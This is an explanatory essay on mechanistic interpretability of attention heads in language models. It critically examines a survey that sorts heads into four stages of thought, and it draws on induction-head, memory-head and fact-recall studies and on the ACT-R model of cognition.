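# Sorting language model attention heads by stages of thought: the four-stage survey and its evidence

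## What an attention head computes and how researchers assign it a function

Attention heads are components of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind most large language models. Roughly speaking, they carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones, and a large model has hundreds or thousands of them. Since about 2019, researchers have studied what particular heads do in trained models and given them names such as induction heads, name mover heads, retrieval heads and successor heads. This work is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. *Attention Heads of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collects about forty of these names and sorts them into four stages inspired by models of human problem solving.

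Whether that sorting holds up depends on what the names mean, and the names depend on what a head computes.

### From tokens to logits

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Zheng and colleagues limit their survey to decoder-only transformers, the design of the GPT and Llama models, where the computation at each position can use only that position and earlier ones. The model converts each token to a vector (a list of $d$ numbers) and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, whose heads run in parallel and move information between positions, and a feed-forward network (FFN, or MLP), which processes each position separately.

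Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running sum at a position the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless some component removes it. The stream is hundreds of numbers wide in small models and can reach tens of thousands in large ones, while a single head often works with 64 or 128. Two heads can therefore write to separate parts of the stream without interacting.

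At the last token of the prompt, the END position, the model multiplies the finished vector by a matrix $W_U$, which yields one score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Since everything in the stream got there by addition, the logits also split into a sum, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write in essence as

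$$\text{logits} = \sum_{\text{heads}} (\text{head output})\,W_U + \sum_{\text{FFNs}} (\text{FFN output})\,W_U + x_{\text{END}}\,W_U$$

where $x_{\text{END}}$ is the vector that the last token started with. So one can take a single head and calculate how many points it adds directly to the logit of "Rome". A head's indirect effects, which pass through later heads and FFNs, turn up in those components' terms instead of its own.

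### Inside one head

At position $i$, a head adds the following to the residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\; x_j W_V W_O \qquad\qquad a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}\right)$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$, $d_h$ is the size of the head, and the four $W$ matrices are fixed after training. The softmax runs over positions, so the weights $a_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step that Zheng and colleagues also omit. Researchers say that a head "attends to", "reads from" and "writes to" positions as shorthand for this arithmetic.

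The formula has two parts. The product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$, called the QK circuit, takes the vectors at two positions and returns a score. These scores determine which positions the head attends to. The product $W_V W_O$, called the OV circuit, turns the vector at an attended position into what the head adds at the current position.

Elhage and colleagues stress that a head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends, is separable from its OV circuit, which determines how the attended token affects the output. This separation can cause errors. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". At both "in" and "at", the head attends to "keep". The OV circuit receives only "keep", so it raises "mind" and "bay" together, and the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often saw such errors in their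 one-layer models.

In a model with no FFNs, researchers can multiply both circuits out over the whole vocabulary, as *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) does. This produces one table of attention scores for every pair of tokens and another of each attended token's effect on every logit. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has some 2.5 billion entries. In a deeper model, the vectors a head reads also contain the output of earlier layers, so these tables cover only part of what the head computes.

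### An induction head, with numbers

The best-known type of head, the induction head, depends on earlier layers. Elhage and colleagues found induction heads in attention-only models with two layers. When a text contains "A B … A", an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. The example below uses the five tokens *start*, A, B, C, A, where *start* marks the beginning of the text. It follows the mechanism Elhage and colleagues describe, but the numbers are invented.

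Layer 1 contains a previous-token head. Its QK circuit scores positions by location, giving, say, 10 to the position just before the current one and 0 to all the others. With only a few zeros, softmax turns the 10 into a weight above 0.999, so the head in effect copies only the previous token. Its OV circuit writes that token into a different part of the residual stream from the position's own token. After layer 1, the stream at B therefore encodes both the current token, B, and the previous token, A.

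The induction head is in layer 2. At the final A, its QK circuit compares the current token with the previous-token record at every position. Suppose a match scores 8 and a mismatch scores 0. If the head has size 4, dividing by $\sqrt{4}$ reduces the match score to 4.

| Position | Token | Previous token on record | Score from the final A | Softmax weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *start* | *start* | 0 | 0.017 |
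| 2 | A | *start* | 0 | 0.017 |
| 3 | B | A | 4 | 0.932 |
| 4 | C | B | 0 | 0.017 |
| 5 | A | C | 0 | 0.017 |

The attention weight on B is $e^4/(e^4+4) \approx 54.6/58.6 \approx 0.93$. The head attends to B rather than the earlier A because the record it matches is stored at B's position and contains the identity of the preceding token, A.

The last step is copying. Suppose the OV circuit converts full attention on a token into 3 points on that token's logit. The head then adds $3 \times 0.932 = 2.80$ to the logit for B, 0.10 to the logit for A (which occurs twice) and 0.05 each to the logits for C and *start*. If nothing else in the model contributed to the logits, the probability of B would rise from 25% to about 84%. The computation doesn't depend on what A and B are, which is why induction heads also work on repeated strings of random tokens.

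Elhage and colleagues call the link between the two heads K-composition because the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys ($x_j W_K$). Real models are more complicated than this two-head account. After fixing a software bug, the team reported that two induction heads in their two-layer model also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) provides good evidence that the one-place shift matters. The paper measures in-context learning as the drop in a model's prediction error between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Early in training, models with two or more layers suddenly improve on this measure, but one-layer models do not. One-layer models also showed this improvement when the researchers built the shift into the architecture by mixing the previous token's key into each position's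 key.

### Circuits and the methods for finding them

The two heads form a small circuit, meaning a set of connected components that produce a particular behaviour. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives another made-up example, in which a previous-token head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace" and a neuron in an FFN responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Researchers who find a circuit may conclude that the behaviour depends on these components and not on the rest of the model, at least on the inputs they tried.

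Ablation removes a component's contribution, by setting it to zero or to its average over a dataset, to see what fails. Ablating the induction head in the example above drops the probability of B back to 25%, which suggests that the prediction depends on that head. Ablating the previous-token head instead makes every score 0 and every weight 0.2, so the induction head writes 0.6 for B and 1.2 for A, and the probability of B falls to about 21%. Both heads are necessary, and these results do not show which of them does the copying.

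Activation patching replaces a component's output in one run with its output from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda run a model on "The Louvre is in", save its activations, and then run it on "The Colosseum is in" with one saved activation pasted over the original. If the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", the component probably carries information about which landmark the sentence is about. Pasting from an Italian version of the Colosseum sentence would identify components that track the language.

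A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a label from a model's internal activations. If a probe can predict from one head's output whether a statement is true, researchers can conclude that the output contains information about truth. This doesn't show that the model uses the information, so *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) classifies probing as correlational.

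### What it means to say that a head has a function

Every attention head computes the same formula, so assigning one a function means claiming that a short description, such as "copies the token that followed last time", covers what it contributes across some range of inputs. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that such a description can give the cause of a component's activity or its consequences, and recommends giving both. For a head, this means describing which tokens it attends to, what it writes to the residual stream, and what the model does worse without it.

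Researchers assign many labels based on where a head attends. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) assigns roles to 1,088 heads from attention statistics, such as the average weight on the preceding position, on the opening position, or on the previous occurrence of the current token. In the worked example, that last statistic would track attention to the earlier A, whereas the induction pattern that Elhage and colleagues describe attends to B. Swapping one statistic for the other leaves the classification unchanged for 86.9% of heads, so about one label in eight depends on which position is measured. Earlier researchers relied on attention patterns even more. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how the field moved towards intervening on heads after experiments showed that very different patterns could produce the same prediction.

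Researchers measure what a head writes by comparing its output with the direction in the residual stream that raises a given token's logit. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) does this with a dot product, and the 2.80 for B above is the same kind of measurement. This method captures only a head's direct effect on the logit. Olsson and colleagues found a head that, during translation, attends to the matching word in an earlier language but does not always raise the logit of the right word. They guess that later layers process its output further.

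The most demanding test of a head's function is ablation, which means disabling the head and measuring what the model then does worse. Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 head ablations and concluded that almost all in-context learning in small attention-only models comes from induction heads. They ran no ablations on their largest models, and they describe their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning there as correlational.

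*Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) combines these kinds of evidence to study heads that help a model infer a task from examples in its prompt. It assigns each head a role by intervening on it, then checks on held-out data whether ablating the group has the predicted effect. It also breaks each head's output down by source position, because a position that receives little attention can still contribute a lot if what the head reads there strongly favors one answer. Few of the named head types have evidence this complete.

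Even then, researchers have to choose how general the description should be. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) studies heads that help a model work out the meaning of ambiguous words. Changes in word position or part of speech disrupted these heads much more easily in a model with 14 million parameters than in one with 410 million. "Disambiguation head" may suit the larger model's heads, while the smaller model's may do something more basic that happens to help with disambiguation. A label can also be too general. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head as one that, on repeated random tokens, attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence and raises that token's logit. The translating head meets both criteria, so the label is correct, but it omits the translation.

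Researchers continue to name new types of head. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Propositional Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) sorts 370 heads of one model, Qwen3-8B, into "splitting", "transmission" and "fact-retrieval" heads. Reordering the prompt raises the total to 397 and the number of splitting heads from 66 to 116.

Zheng and colleagues then assign each named type to a stage of thought. They place the previous-token head under reading the context and the induction head under reasoning. Both heads use the same formula and copy a token from one place to another, but the induction head finds the place by matching content, while the previous-token head looks one position back. The question is whether "reasoning" describes anything in the model beyond "copies the token that followed last time".

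## The four-stage survey and the models of human thought it draws on

Zheng and colleagues label induction heads "reasoning" in a framework they adapted from models of how people solve problems. They kept some parts of those models, merged or dropped others, and changed the order. These changes affect what a head's stage label can mean.

### History and scope

The team comes from the Institute for Advanced Algorithms Research in Shanghai, Tsinghua University and the Research Institute of China Telecom. According to Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-attention-heads*, a copy of the team's repository notes, the preprint was available on 6 September 2024 and the journal *Patterns* accepted the paper on 13 January 2025. *Patterns* published it on 6 February 2025 as *Attention heads of large language models*, dropping "A Survey" from the title. The team kept adding to the repository, which lists twelve papers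 from the first seven weeks of 2025. The maintainers tag these papers by type of head, such as "style head" and "gender head", and not by the four stages.

Zheng and colleagues describe research on heads as scattered and mostly about one head at a time. They wanted to collect the findings, arrange them to show how heads work together, and classify the experiments behind them. They say they know of no earlier survey devoted to the mechanisms of heads in large language models.

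The survey is limited to decoder-only models, so it leaves out the many studies of heads in BERT, an older transformer in which each position can also use later tokens. It describes many conclusions from that period as outdated. It also leaves FFNs out of the four stages and covers them briefly in a separate section.

Leaving out FFNs matters most for knowledge recall. In the repository notes, the team describes a growing body of work that assigns behaviour, inference and analysis to attention and knowledge storage to FFNs. The survey's section on FFNs cites Dai and colleagues, who traced factual knowledge to a few FFN neurons, and Geva and colleagues, who found that heads and FFNs together enrich the representation of a subject and then extract its attributes. The "knowledge recalling" stage contains only heads, so it can cover only part of how a model recalls a fact.

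The definitions of the stages hardly changed between versions of the survey, but their justification did. In an earlier preprint, Zheng and colleagues introduced the four steps as an abstraction "from a behavioral neuroscience perspective" and cited separate research for each step, but mentioned no model of problem solving in that passage. In the journal version, they describe two such models and say that these inspired the stages. They also added a table of seven studies that draw parallels between language models and people, though going by the table's summaries, only one concerns the roles of different heads.

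The authors may have had the two models in mind from the beginning. But the four stages were public before this derivation was, so it seems safer to treat the models as support for the scheme than as its origin.

### The four stages

Zheng and colleagues define each stage twice, once for people and once for attention heads.

| Stage | In a person | In attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge recalling (KR) | Recall learned knowledge relevant to the problem, with the hippocampus activating memories as needed | Retrieve knowledge stored in the model's parameters, through an initial guess or an association with something in the prompt, and write it to the residual stream |
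| In-context identification (ICI) | Take in the structure, syntax and meaning of the problem's text | Use the QK circuit to find structural, syntactic and semantic information, and the OV circuit to write it to the residual stream |
| Latent reasoning (LR) | Combine the text with memories to reach a conclusion, mainly through arithmetic and logical inference | Use the QK circuit for "implicit reasoning" over the residual stream, and the OV circuit to write the result back |
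| Expression preparation (EP) | Put the conclusion into words | Combine earlier results, strengthen the signal for the answer, or fit the output to the user's instructions, for instance by answering in the right language |

The definitions of ICI and LR heads describe the same operation, in which the QK circuit selects and the OV circuit writes. They differ only in the verb used for the QK circuit, which "identifies" information in an ICI head and "reasons" in an LR head. Every QK circuit computes the same kind of score, so a researcher can't tell the two apart by examining the circuits for signs of reasoning. The label has to come from what the head contributes to a particular task.

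LR also covers different things in people and in attention heads. According to the survey, LR in people consists mainly of arithmetic and logic. The survey divides LR heads into those involved in in-context learning (working out a task from examples in the prompt), those associated with truthful or accurate answers, and those specialised for particular tasks. Arithmetic and logic appear mainly among the specialised heads.

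Most known head types fall under ICI and LR, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to researchers' interest in how models use context. If they are right, the counts reflect what people have studied more than how a model divides its heads among the stages. They also say a model may skip EP on simple tasks, where the output of earlier stages may already be good enough to produce the answer.

### Problem solving as building a graph

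One of the two psychological models is the object-attribute-relation (OAR) model, which Wang published in 2007. As Zheng and colleagues describe it, the model represents a person's knowledge as a graph of objects, their attributes and the relations between them. Wang and Chiew used it in a mathematical account of problem solving in 2010. In their account, the solver first uses existing knowledge to identify the objects and attributes in the problem, and builds a smaller graph for that problem. They then search for possible goals and ways to reach them, evaluate the candidates, and search again if none is good enough. The solution consists of relations in the smaller graph.

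As an invented example, suppose Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cy, and someone asks who is oldest. The small graph contains three people, the attribute of age and two "older than" relations. The solver knows that if one person is older than a second, and the second is older than a third, then the first is older than the third. They can therefore add the relation "Ana is older than Cy" to the graph, which answers the question.

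In this account, the solver finishes once the relation is in the graph, so no step corresponds to EP. The account also includes a step that the four stages lack, in which the solver evaluates a candidate solution and decides whether to keep searching.

### How ACT-R works

The other model, ACT-R (Adaptive Character of Thought – Rational), is a theory of cognition developed mainly by John Anderson at Carnegie Mellon University. Researchers also use it as software to simulate how people perform tasks. Zheng and colleagues describe it as having five modules: perception, working memory, procedural memory, declarative memory and motor.

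The survey's five modules seem to come from the Common Model of Cognition, a more general, abstract theory. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, presents the same five as the modules of this theory. ACT-R shares the theory's structure with Soar, a system designed mainly for building AI agents. According to Laird, working memory in ACT-R itself consists of buffers attached to the other modules, and the number of modules depends on the task. *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI* (2025) counts eight main modules in recent versions, plus a central system that applies the rules. The survey therefore simplifies ACT-R, although the five modules are enough to explain the basic cycle.

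The cycle, as Laird describes it, runs as follows:

1. Perception delivers changes to working memory, which holds the current picture of the situation along with the person's goals.
2. Procedural memory contains knowledge of how to act, which ACT-R represents as if-then rules. The system compares the "if" parts with the contents of working memory, then selects and carries out one rule. In models of human behaviour this takes about 50 milliseconds.
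3. The rule changes working memory. It can also start a movement, adjust perception or request a fact from declarative memory, which stores long-term facts and experiences.
4. To request a fact, the rule supplies a cue, which is a partial description of the item it needs. The retrieved item goes into working memory, where the next rule can use it.

Only one rule can fire at a time, which *Xapagy* (2011) describes as a serial bottleneck. Laird adds that complex thought comes from long sequences of these cycles, without separate modules for planning or language processing. ACT-R therefore has no reasoning module that could correspond to the LR stage, because the whole system does the reasoning.

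Zheng and colleagues summarise the cycle a little differently from Laird. They describe working memory as retrieving rules from procedural memory and, if more knowledge is needed, facts from declarative memory. In Laird's account, the modules exchange information through working memory and a rule triggers the retrieval of a fact, so recall happens during reasoning, when a particular step triggers it.

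Whitehill (2013), in *Understanding ACT-R*, illustrates this with a student adding 36 and 23. He gives six rules that are enough for any addition of two numbers, and for this problem they fire seven times:

| Firing | What the rule responds to | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The goal is to add two numbers | Sets the subgoal of processing the columns |
| 2 | There is a column to process | Turns to the units column |
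| 3 | The digits are 6 and 3, and their sum is below 10 | Writes 9 |
| 4 | There is another column | Turns to the tens column |
| 5 | The digits are 3 and 2, and their sum is below 10 | Writes 5 |
| 6 | There are no more columns | Drops the subgoal |
| 7 | All the columns are done | Drops the goal, leaving 59 |

Whitehill assumes that the student can already add single digits, either from memory or by counting. A student who has memorised the sums recalls 6 + 3 = 9 at the third firing and 3 + 2 = 5 at the fifth, each time after reading the digits. The student also writes part of the answer before dealing with the tens column. In terms of the four stages, the student reads, recalls, reasons and expresses a result for one column, then repeats the stages for the next.

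Practice can shorten the process. After adding the same numbers many times, the student may acquire a single rule: if the goal is to add 36 and 23, write 59. The student no longer has to recall the individual sums, because that knowledge is now part of the rule. Whitehill notes that ACT-R does not specify when this happens.

### What the survey kept, merged and dropped

Zheng and colleagues say only that the two models inspired their stages, and do not match the modules to the stages one by one. The closest match seems to be this:

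| In ACT-R | Nearest stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | ICI | Narrowed to reading text, and merged with interpreting it |
| Working memory | None | Dropped as a separate part |
| Procedural memory | LR | Became reasoning in general, without a choice between rules |
| Declarative memory | KR | Kept, but moved to the front and no longer tied to a cue |
| Motor | EP | Changed from carrying out an action to preparing words |

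Dropping the choice between rules removes a large part of ACT-R. Several rules may fit the same situation, and Whitehill gives the formula that ACT-R uses to value each one:

$$V = pG - C$$

Here $p$ is the probability of reaching the goal if the rule fires, $G$ is the value of the goal, and $C$ is the expected cost. If $G$ is 20, a rule with a 90% chance of success and a cost of 5 has a value of 13, while a rule with a 60% chance and a cost of 1 has a value of 11. The first rule is therefore the better choice, although ACT-R also considers how long each rule takes to match and whether to wait for a better one. None of the four stages covers this kind of comparison.

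ACT-R's distinction between knowing facts and knowing how to do things is also less clear in a language model, which stores both in its parameters. Zheng and colleagues define KR as retrieving knowledge from the parameters, so a head that applies a learned habit could count as recalling knowledge, even though ACT-R would treat the habit as a rule. They place under KR a type of head that favours "no" in yes-or-no questions, and suggest that the bias comes from negative expressions the model saw in training.

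### Recall before reading

As Zheng and colleagues describe them, both psychological models begin with the problem. Wang and Chiew's solver identifies the problem's contents before searching for solutions, and ACT-R receives input from the environment before any rule fires. Zheng and colleagues then summarize both models as being about how people retrieve knowledge, understand problems and carry out actions. They put retrieval first in both this summary and their four stages, and don't explain the change in order.

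The survey defines KR as recalling knowledge relevant to the issue at hand, but a person has to know what the issue is before recalling anything relevant to it. In ACT-R, the cue specifies what to retrieve, so a student adding 36 and 23 can't request 6 + 3 before seeing the 6 and the 3.

Knowledge seems to be available from the start of problem solving, which is some reason to put it first. Wang and Chiew's solver needs existing knowledge to recognise the objects in a problem, and a student needs to know what a digit is before reading one. A language model's knowledge is also in its parameters before any prompt arrives. But none of this shows that retrieving a particular fact is the first step.

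An attention head can't recall knowledge before reading its input, because its output depends on the vectors at the positions it attends to. Zheng and colleagues' list of KR heads reflects this. They describe memory heads as taking in the user's context and intermediate results, while the other three types take in answer options or the wording of a yes-or-no question. They also explain that FFNs in the early layers enrich the representation of the people or things mentioned in the prompt, and that memory heads then retrieve facts about them.

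The journal version comes somewhat closer to this order. In the preprint, Zheng and colleagues wrote that KR heads add what they recall to the residual stream "as initial data". They later changed this to "initial data or supplementary information", which allows for recall in the middle of a computation.

If ICI came first in the list, calling a head a KR head would mean, more precisely, that it uses stored knowledge about something the model has already read. Researchers would then expect to find KR heads after the components that identify a sentence's subject, and would have less reason to look for them in the earliest layers.

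### Stages as a graph and as layers

Zheng and colleagues would probably reply that the order of the list doesn't matter much, because they describe the stages as a graph whose parts can follow one another and repeat. A person may read part of a problem, recall something relevant and read on, or get stuck while reasoning and go back for more information. Zheng and colleagues claim that people and language models both work this way.

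Repetition works differently in a model, however. To predict a single token, a transformer runs through its layers once, in a fixed order. Within that pass, it can repeat a stage only if a later layer contains heads that do the same kind of work. When it writes a longer answer, it runs through all its layers again for each new token.

The survey also maps the stages onto layers. It divides a model into shallow, middle and deep thirds, which in the twelve-layer GPT-2 Small are layers 1–4, 5–8 and 9–12. Roughly, the early stages belong to earlier layers and EP to the deepest ones. The journal version adds that this holds only in most cases, and that models sometimes return to KR or ICI in deeper layers. One of its examples is multiple-choice questions, where the model first works out the answer as text, then an ICI head moves that text to the END position and an LR head matches it to the right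 letter. The ICI step, which counts as reading the context, therefore comes after the model has already inferred an answer.

The survey places three of its four types of KR head in the middle layers and the fourth, memory heads, in both the shallow and middle layers. This fits poorly with a scheme that lists recall first. The evidence for EP is more consistent, since four of its five types appear in the deep layers and the fifth in the middle or deep layers. But this is partly true by definition, because a head can't strengthen the signal for an answer until the model has computed one.

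The scheme is hard to test because its stages can repeat in any order, so no sequence of heads would count as evidence against it. Evidence could count against the layer map, but the survey doesn't report how many heads fit it and how many don't, so it is hard to know how far to rely on the phrase "the majority of cases."

### Overlap between stages

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their categories "may not be perfectly orthogonal" and that the stages may overlap. They say this is because the field lacks a rigorous definition of the overall framework.

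Some of the overlap, though, comes from the way heads work. Suppose a model is completing "The Louvre is in", and one head at the END position attends to "Louvre" and raises the logit for "Paris". Its QK circuit has found the important word in the prompt, which fits ICI. Its OV circuit has turned that word into a fact learned in training, which fits KR. The head also adds directly to the answer's logit, which partly fits EP. The survey's definitions give no rule for choosing among these stages.

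## The heads filed under knowledge recall and context reading

The Louvre example doesn't separate recall from reading, because a head has to read "Louvre" to supply "Paris". *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (Jin, Cao and colleagues, 2024) puts the two in conflict with prompts that begin with a false statement, such as "The capital of France is Rome", and then ask for the capital of France. A model answers "Rome" if it relies on the prompt and "Paris" if it relies on what it learned in training.

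Jin and colleagues call the heads that favour "Paris" memory heads and the heads that favour "Rome" context heads. Zheng and colleagues file memory heads under KR and context heads under ICI, so a single experiment accounts for entries in two stages.

### Memory heads and context heads

Jin and colleagues analysed GPT-2 XL, which has 1,200 heads in 48 layers, and GPT-J, which has 28 layers. They used only countries whose capitals the model already knew, so a model that answered "Rome" did know the right answer.

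The method finds the heads that matter using gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a head's output would change the model's prediction error. It computes this sensitivity for the remembered answer and for the prompt's answer, then takes the difference. It labels the 5% of heads that most favour the remembered answer as memory heads, and the 5% that most favour the prompt's answer as context heads. In GPT-2 XL, this cut-off always gives 60 of each, whether or not a natural gap separates them from the other heads.

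Jin and colleagues got stronger evidence by removing heads. To choose which ones, they replaced the gradients with path patching, a form of activation patching that changes one head's output and holds all the other heads fixed. To score a head's support for "Rome", they patched in its output from a run where a placeholder replaced the false capital. For "Paris", the placeholder replaced the country instead. They then zeroed the outputs of the heads that worked most strongly against the desired answer.

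In GPT-2 XL, removing some heads raised the share of remembered answers from 59.2% to 97.9%, while removing others raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 40.8% to 68.9%. Across eight models, the average share rose from 49.7% to 93.7% for remembered answers and from 50.3% to 88.8% for answers taken from the prompt. Removing heads selected using questions about capitals also affected answers about other relations, though less strongly. In GPT-2 XL, the share of remembered answers rose from 42.2% to 74.4% for official languages and from 41.5% to 53.1% for continents.

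So these groups of heads affect which source the model uses. But Jin and colleagues warn that the heads may have other functions, and say they did not explore how removing the heads affects the model's other abilities.

Context heads fit ICI well, since they copy from the prompt. Memory heads are harder to place because they also depend on the prompt. Jin and colleagues found that the remembered answer became less likely when they stopped the END position from attending to the country in the false statement, and that answer became more likely when they blocked attention to the false capital. Both kinds of head read the false statement, but memory heads use "France" and context heads use "Rome".

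A further experiment shows that a model can answer correctly without using a memory head. Jin and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false statement about the same capital, and it chose the true one 97.6% of the time. It copied the answer from the true statement instead of extracting it from the country's name, as it had before. Zheng and colleagues assign this kind of copying to in-context identification (ICI).

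### Where memory heads sit

Zheng and colleagues place memory heads in the shallow or middle layers, but Jin and colleagues place them in "middle-to-late layers". In GPT-2 XL, the attention blocks extract answers mainly between layers 24 and 48. With the survey's division into thirds, that model's middle third ends at layer 32, so this range covers about half of the middle third, all of the deep third and none of the shallow third.

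The word "shallow" in the survey's entry may come from the early FFNs that enrich a subject before memory heads retrieve facts about it. This order does not imply that the heads are also in shallow layers.

Later evidence also points to the second half of the network. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) repeated the false-capital test on 31 models from four families, using the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into logits as if the model stopped there. In every family, the remembered answer and the prompt's answer separated decisively only in the second half of the layers. Because the residual stream is the sum of everything written to it so far, this method can't identify the heads responsible. But the result makes it harder to argue that GPT-2 XL is unusual.

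If memory heads belong in KR, the best-supported KR entry occupies some of the same layers as EP, which the survey puts last. In the survey's account, models can return to KR in deeper layers, but heads seem to normally do their recall in those layers.

### Heads that switch sides

Jin and colleagues suggested that memory heads and context heads might be mutually exclusive. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested this using either a single false sentence, as before, or a fluent paragraph that supported the false claim. The table shows how much the probability of the prompt's false answer changed in the model Gemma when they removed each of four influential heads.

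| Head (layer, number) | Single false sentence | Supporting paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | +0.18 | +0.04 |
| 15, 6 | +0.16 | +0.08 |
| 9, 3 | +0.13 | −0.17 |
| 13, 5 | +0.11 | −0.13 |

Li and colleagues call all four heads "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the false answer would be a memory head in Jin and colleagues' sense. The effects of heads 9,3 and 13,5 reversed between the two conditions, so neither name fits them in both.

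Li and colleagues attribute the reversals to the heads' input. A head computes the same function on every prompt, but earlier layers pass it different vectors when the context is longer or more persuasive. This could also explain why removing more heads did not always help. In the paragraph condition, removing one head raised the probability of the answer the researchers wanted from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the top three raised it to 0.24, but removing the top ten raised it only to 0.14.

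These results don't overturn the earlier ones. Jin and colleagues rewrote their false statements as short documents, and removing heads chosen on single sentences still raised GPT-2 XL's use of memory from 47.2% to 93.3%. Perhaps a group of heads can keep its overall tendency even if some of its heads change roles. Li and colleagues also did this part of their analysis mainly on one model and one kind of fact. Still, it seems safer to call a head a memory head only for a given kind of prompt.

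Even how much the whole model relies on memory rather than the prompt depends on the wording. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question could shift the use of memory by up to 95 percentage points, as it did in Qwen3-14B when the question was replaced by a sentence starting with "Of course". In the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the prompt's false statement and the question raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same filler often had the opposite effect. Fouilhé and colleagues did not test individual heads, but heads are scored on prompts with a particular wording, so the most important heads may change when the wording does.

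### How a fact reaches the answer

The heads are only the last part of factual recall. Consider the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of". Geva and colleagues described three steps, which Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, summarise as follows:

1. FFNs enrich the subject. As the model processes "Colosseum", they add facts about it to the residual stream at that position, such as its city and its country. The words "country of" come later in the prompt, so the FFNs can't yet select the fact that the question needs.
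2. Information about the relation, "country of", moves to the END position.
3. Attention heads in later layers extract the relevant attribute from the subject's position and write it at END.

Jin and colleagues arrived at a similar order, in which the model also processes the subject and the question before a head extracts the fact. Removing FFN updates had a large effect on the prediction in early layers but little or none in late layers, while the attention blocks mattered for the last token in the middle and late layers.

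Chughtai and colleagues looked more closely at the heads in Pythia-2.8b. They wrote their own set of prompts about facts such as countries, capitals and sports, and used those where the right answer was among the model's ten highest logits. Since a head's output is a sum over the positions it attends to, they could split its effect on a logit by source. In the notation used earlier, the part that comes from a group of tokens $G$ is

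$$D_G = \sum_{j \in G} a_{\text{END},j}\; x_j W_V W_O\, u_t$$

where $u_t$ is the column of $W_U$ for the answer token $t$. One group consists of the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and the other of the relation tokens ("is in the country of").

Subject heads get nearly all their effect from the subject tokens. They promote facts about the subject even when the question is about something else. For example, when a prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from, at least one subject head still promotes "basketball". Relation heads get nearly all their effect from the relation tokens, and promote many countries about equally. Mixed heads draw on both. FFNs at the END position also promote many answers of the right type.

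Chughtai and colleagues argue that the model adds these contributions together, and that no single one is enough. The table uses invented numbers for how much each component adds to three logits.

| Component | Italy | Rome | Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject head | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |
| Relation head | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| FFNs at END | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Total | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The subject head alone leaves Italy tied with Rome, at about 47% each if these are the only candidates, and the relation head alone leaves it tied with Spain. Together, the two heads and the FFNs give Italy about 82%. This would explain why the tokens with the highest logits in Pythia on such prompts include both irrelevant facts about the subject and other answers of the right type.

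### One experiment filed under three stages

Zheng and colleagues place heads from one study under three stages. They list subject heads and relation heads under ICI and mixed heads under EP. But in a worked example, they put the subject and relation heads under KR, where these heads prompt the model to recall that the answer should be a person's name.

The subject heads look especially out of place in ICI. Like memory heads, they attend to the subject and extract a fact that the prompt doesn't state. Chughtai et al. and Jin et al. used different tests and focused on different models, so it's unclear whether subject heads and memory heads would be the same heads in a single model. But the descriptions of the two types are too similar to justify putting them in different stages.

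The EP label for mixed heads seems to rest on a misreading. Zheng and colleagues describe mixed heads as combining the outputs of subject heads, relation heads and others. Chughtai and colleagues describe a mixed head as making two separate additive updates, one from the subject tokens and one from the relation tokens. The outputs of different heads are added in the residual stream, and no special head does this. The idea of integration has some basis, because subject information does reach the relation tokens before a mixed head reads them, but Chughtai and colleagues say they did not study this rigorously.

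Chughtai and colleagues separate the three types with a threshold. They average each head's effect over prompts with the same relation and calculate the ratio of the subject part to the relation part. A head is a subject head if this ratio is above 10, a relation head if the inverse is above 10, and a mixed head otherwise. A head that gets 2.2 points from the subject and 0.2 from the relation has a ratio of 11 and counts as a subject head, while one with 1.8 and 0.2 has a ratio of 9 and counts as mixed. It would be odd to assign these two heads to different stages of thought.

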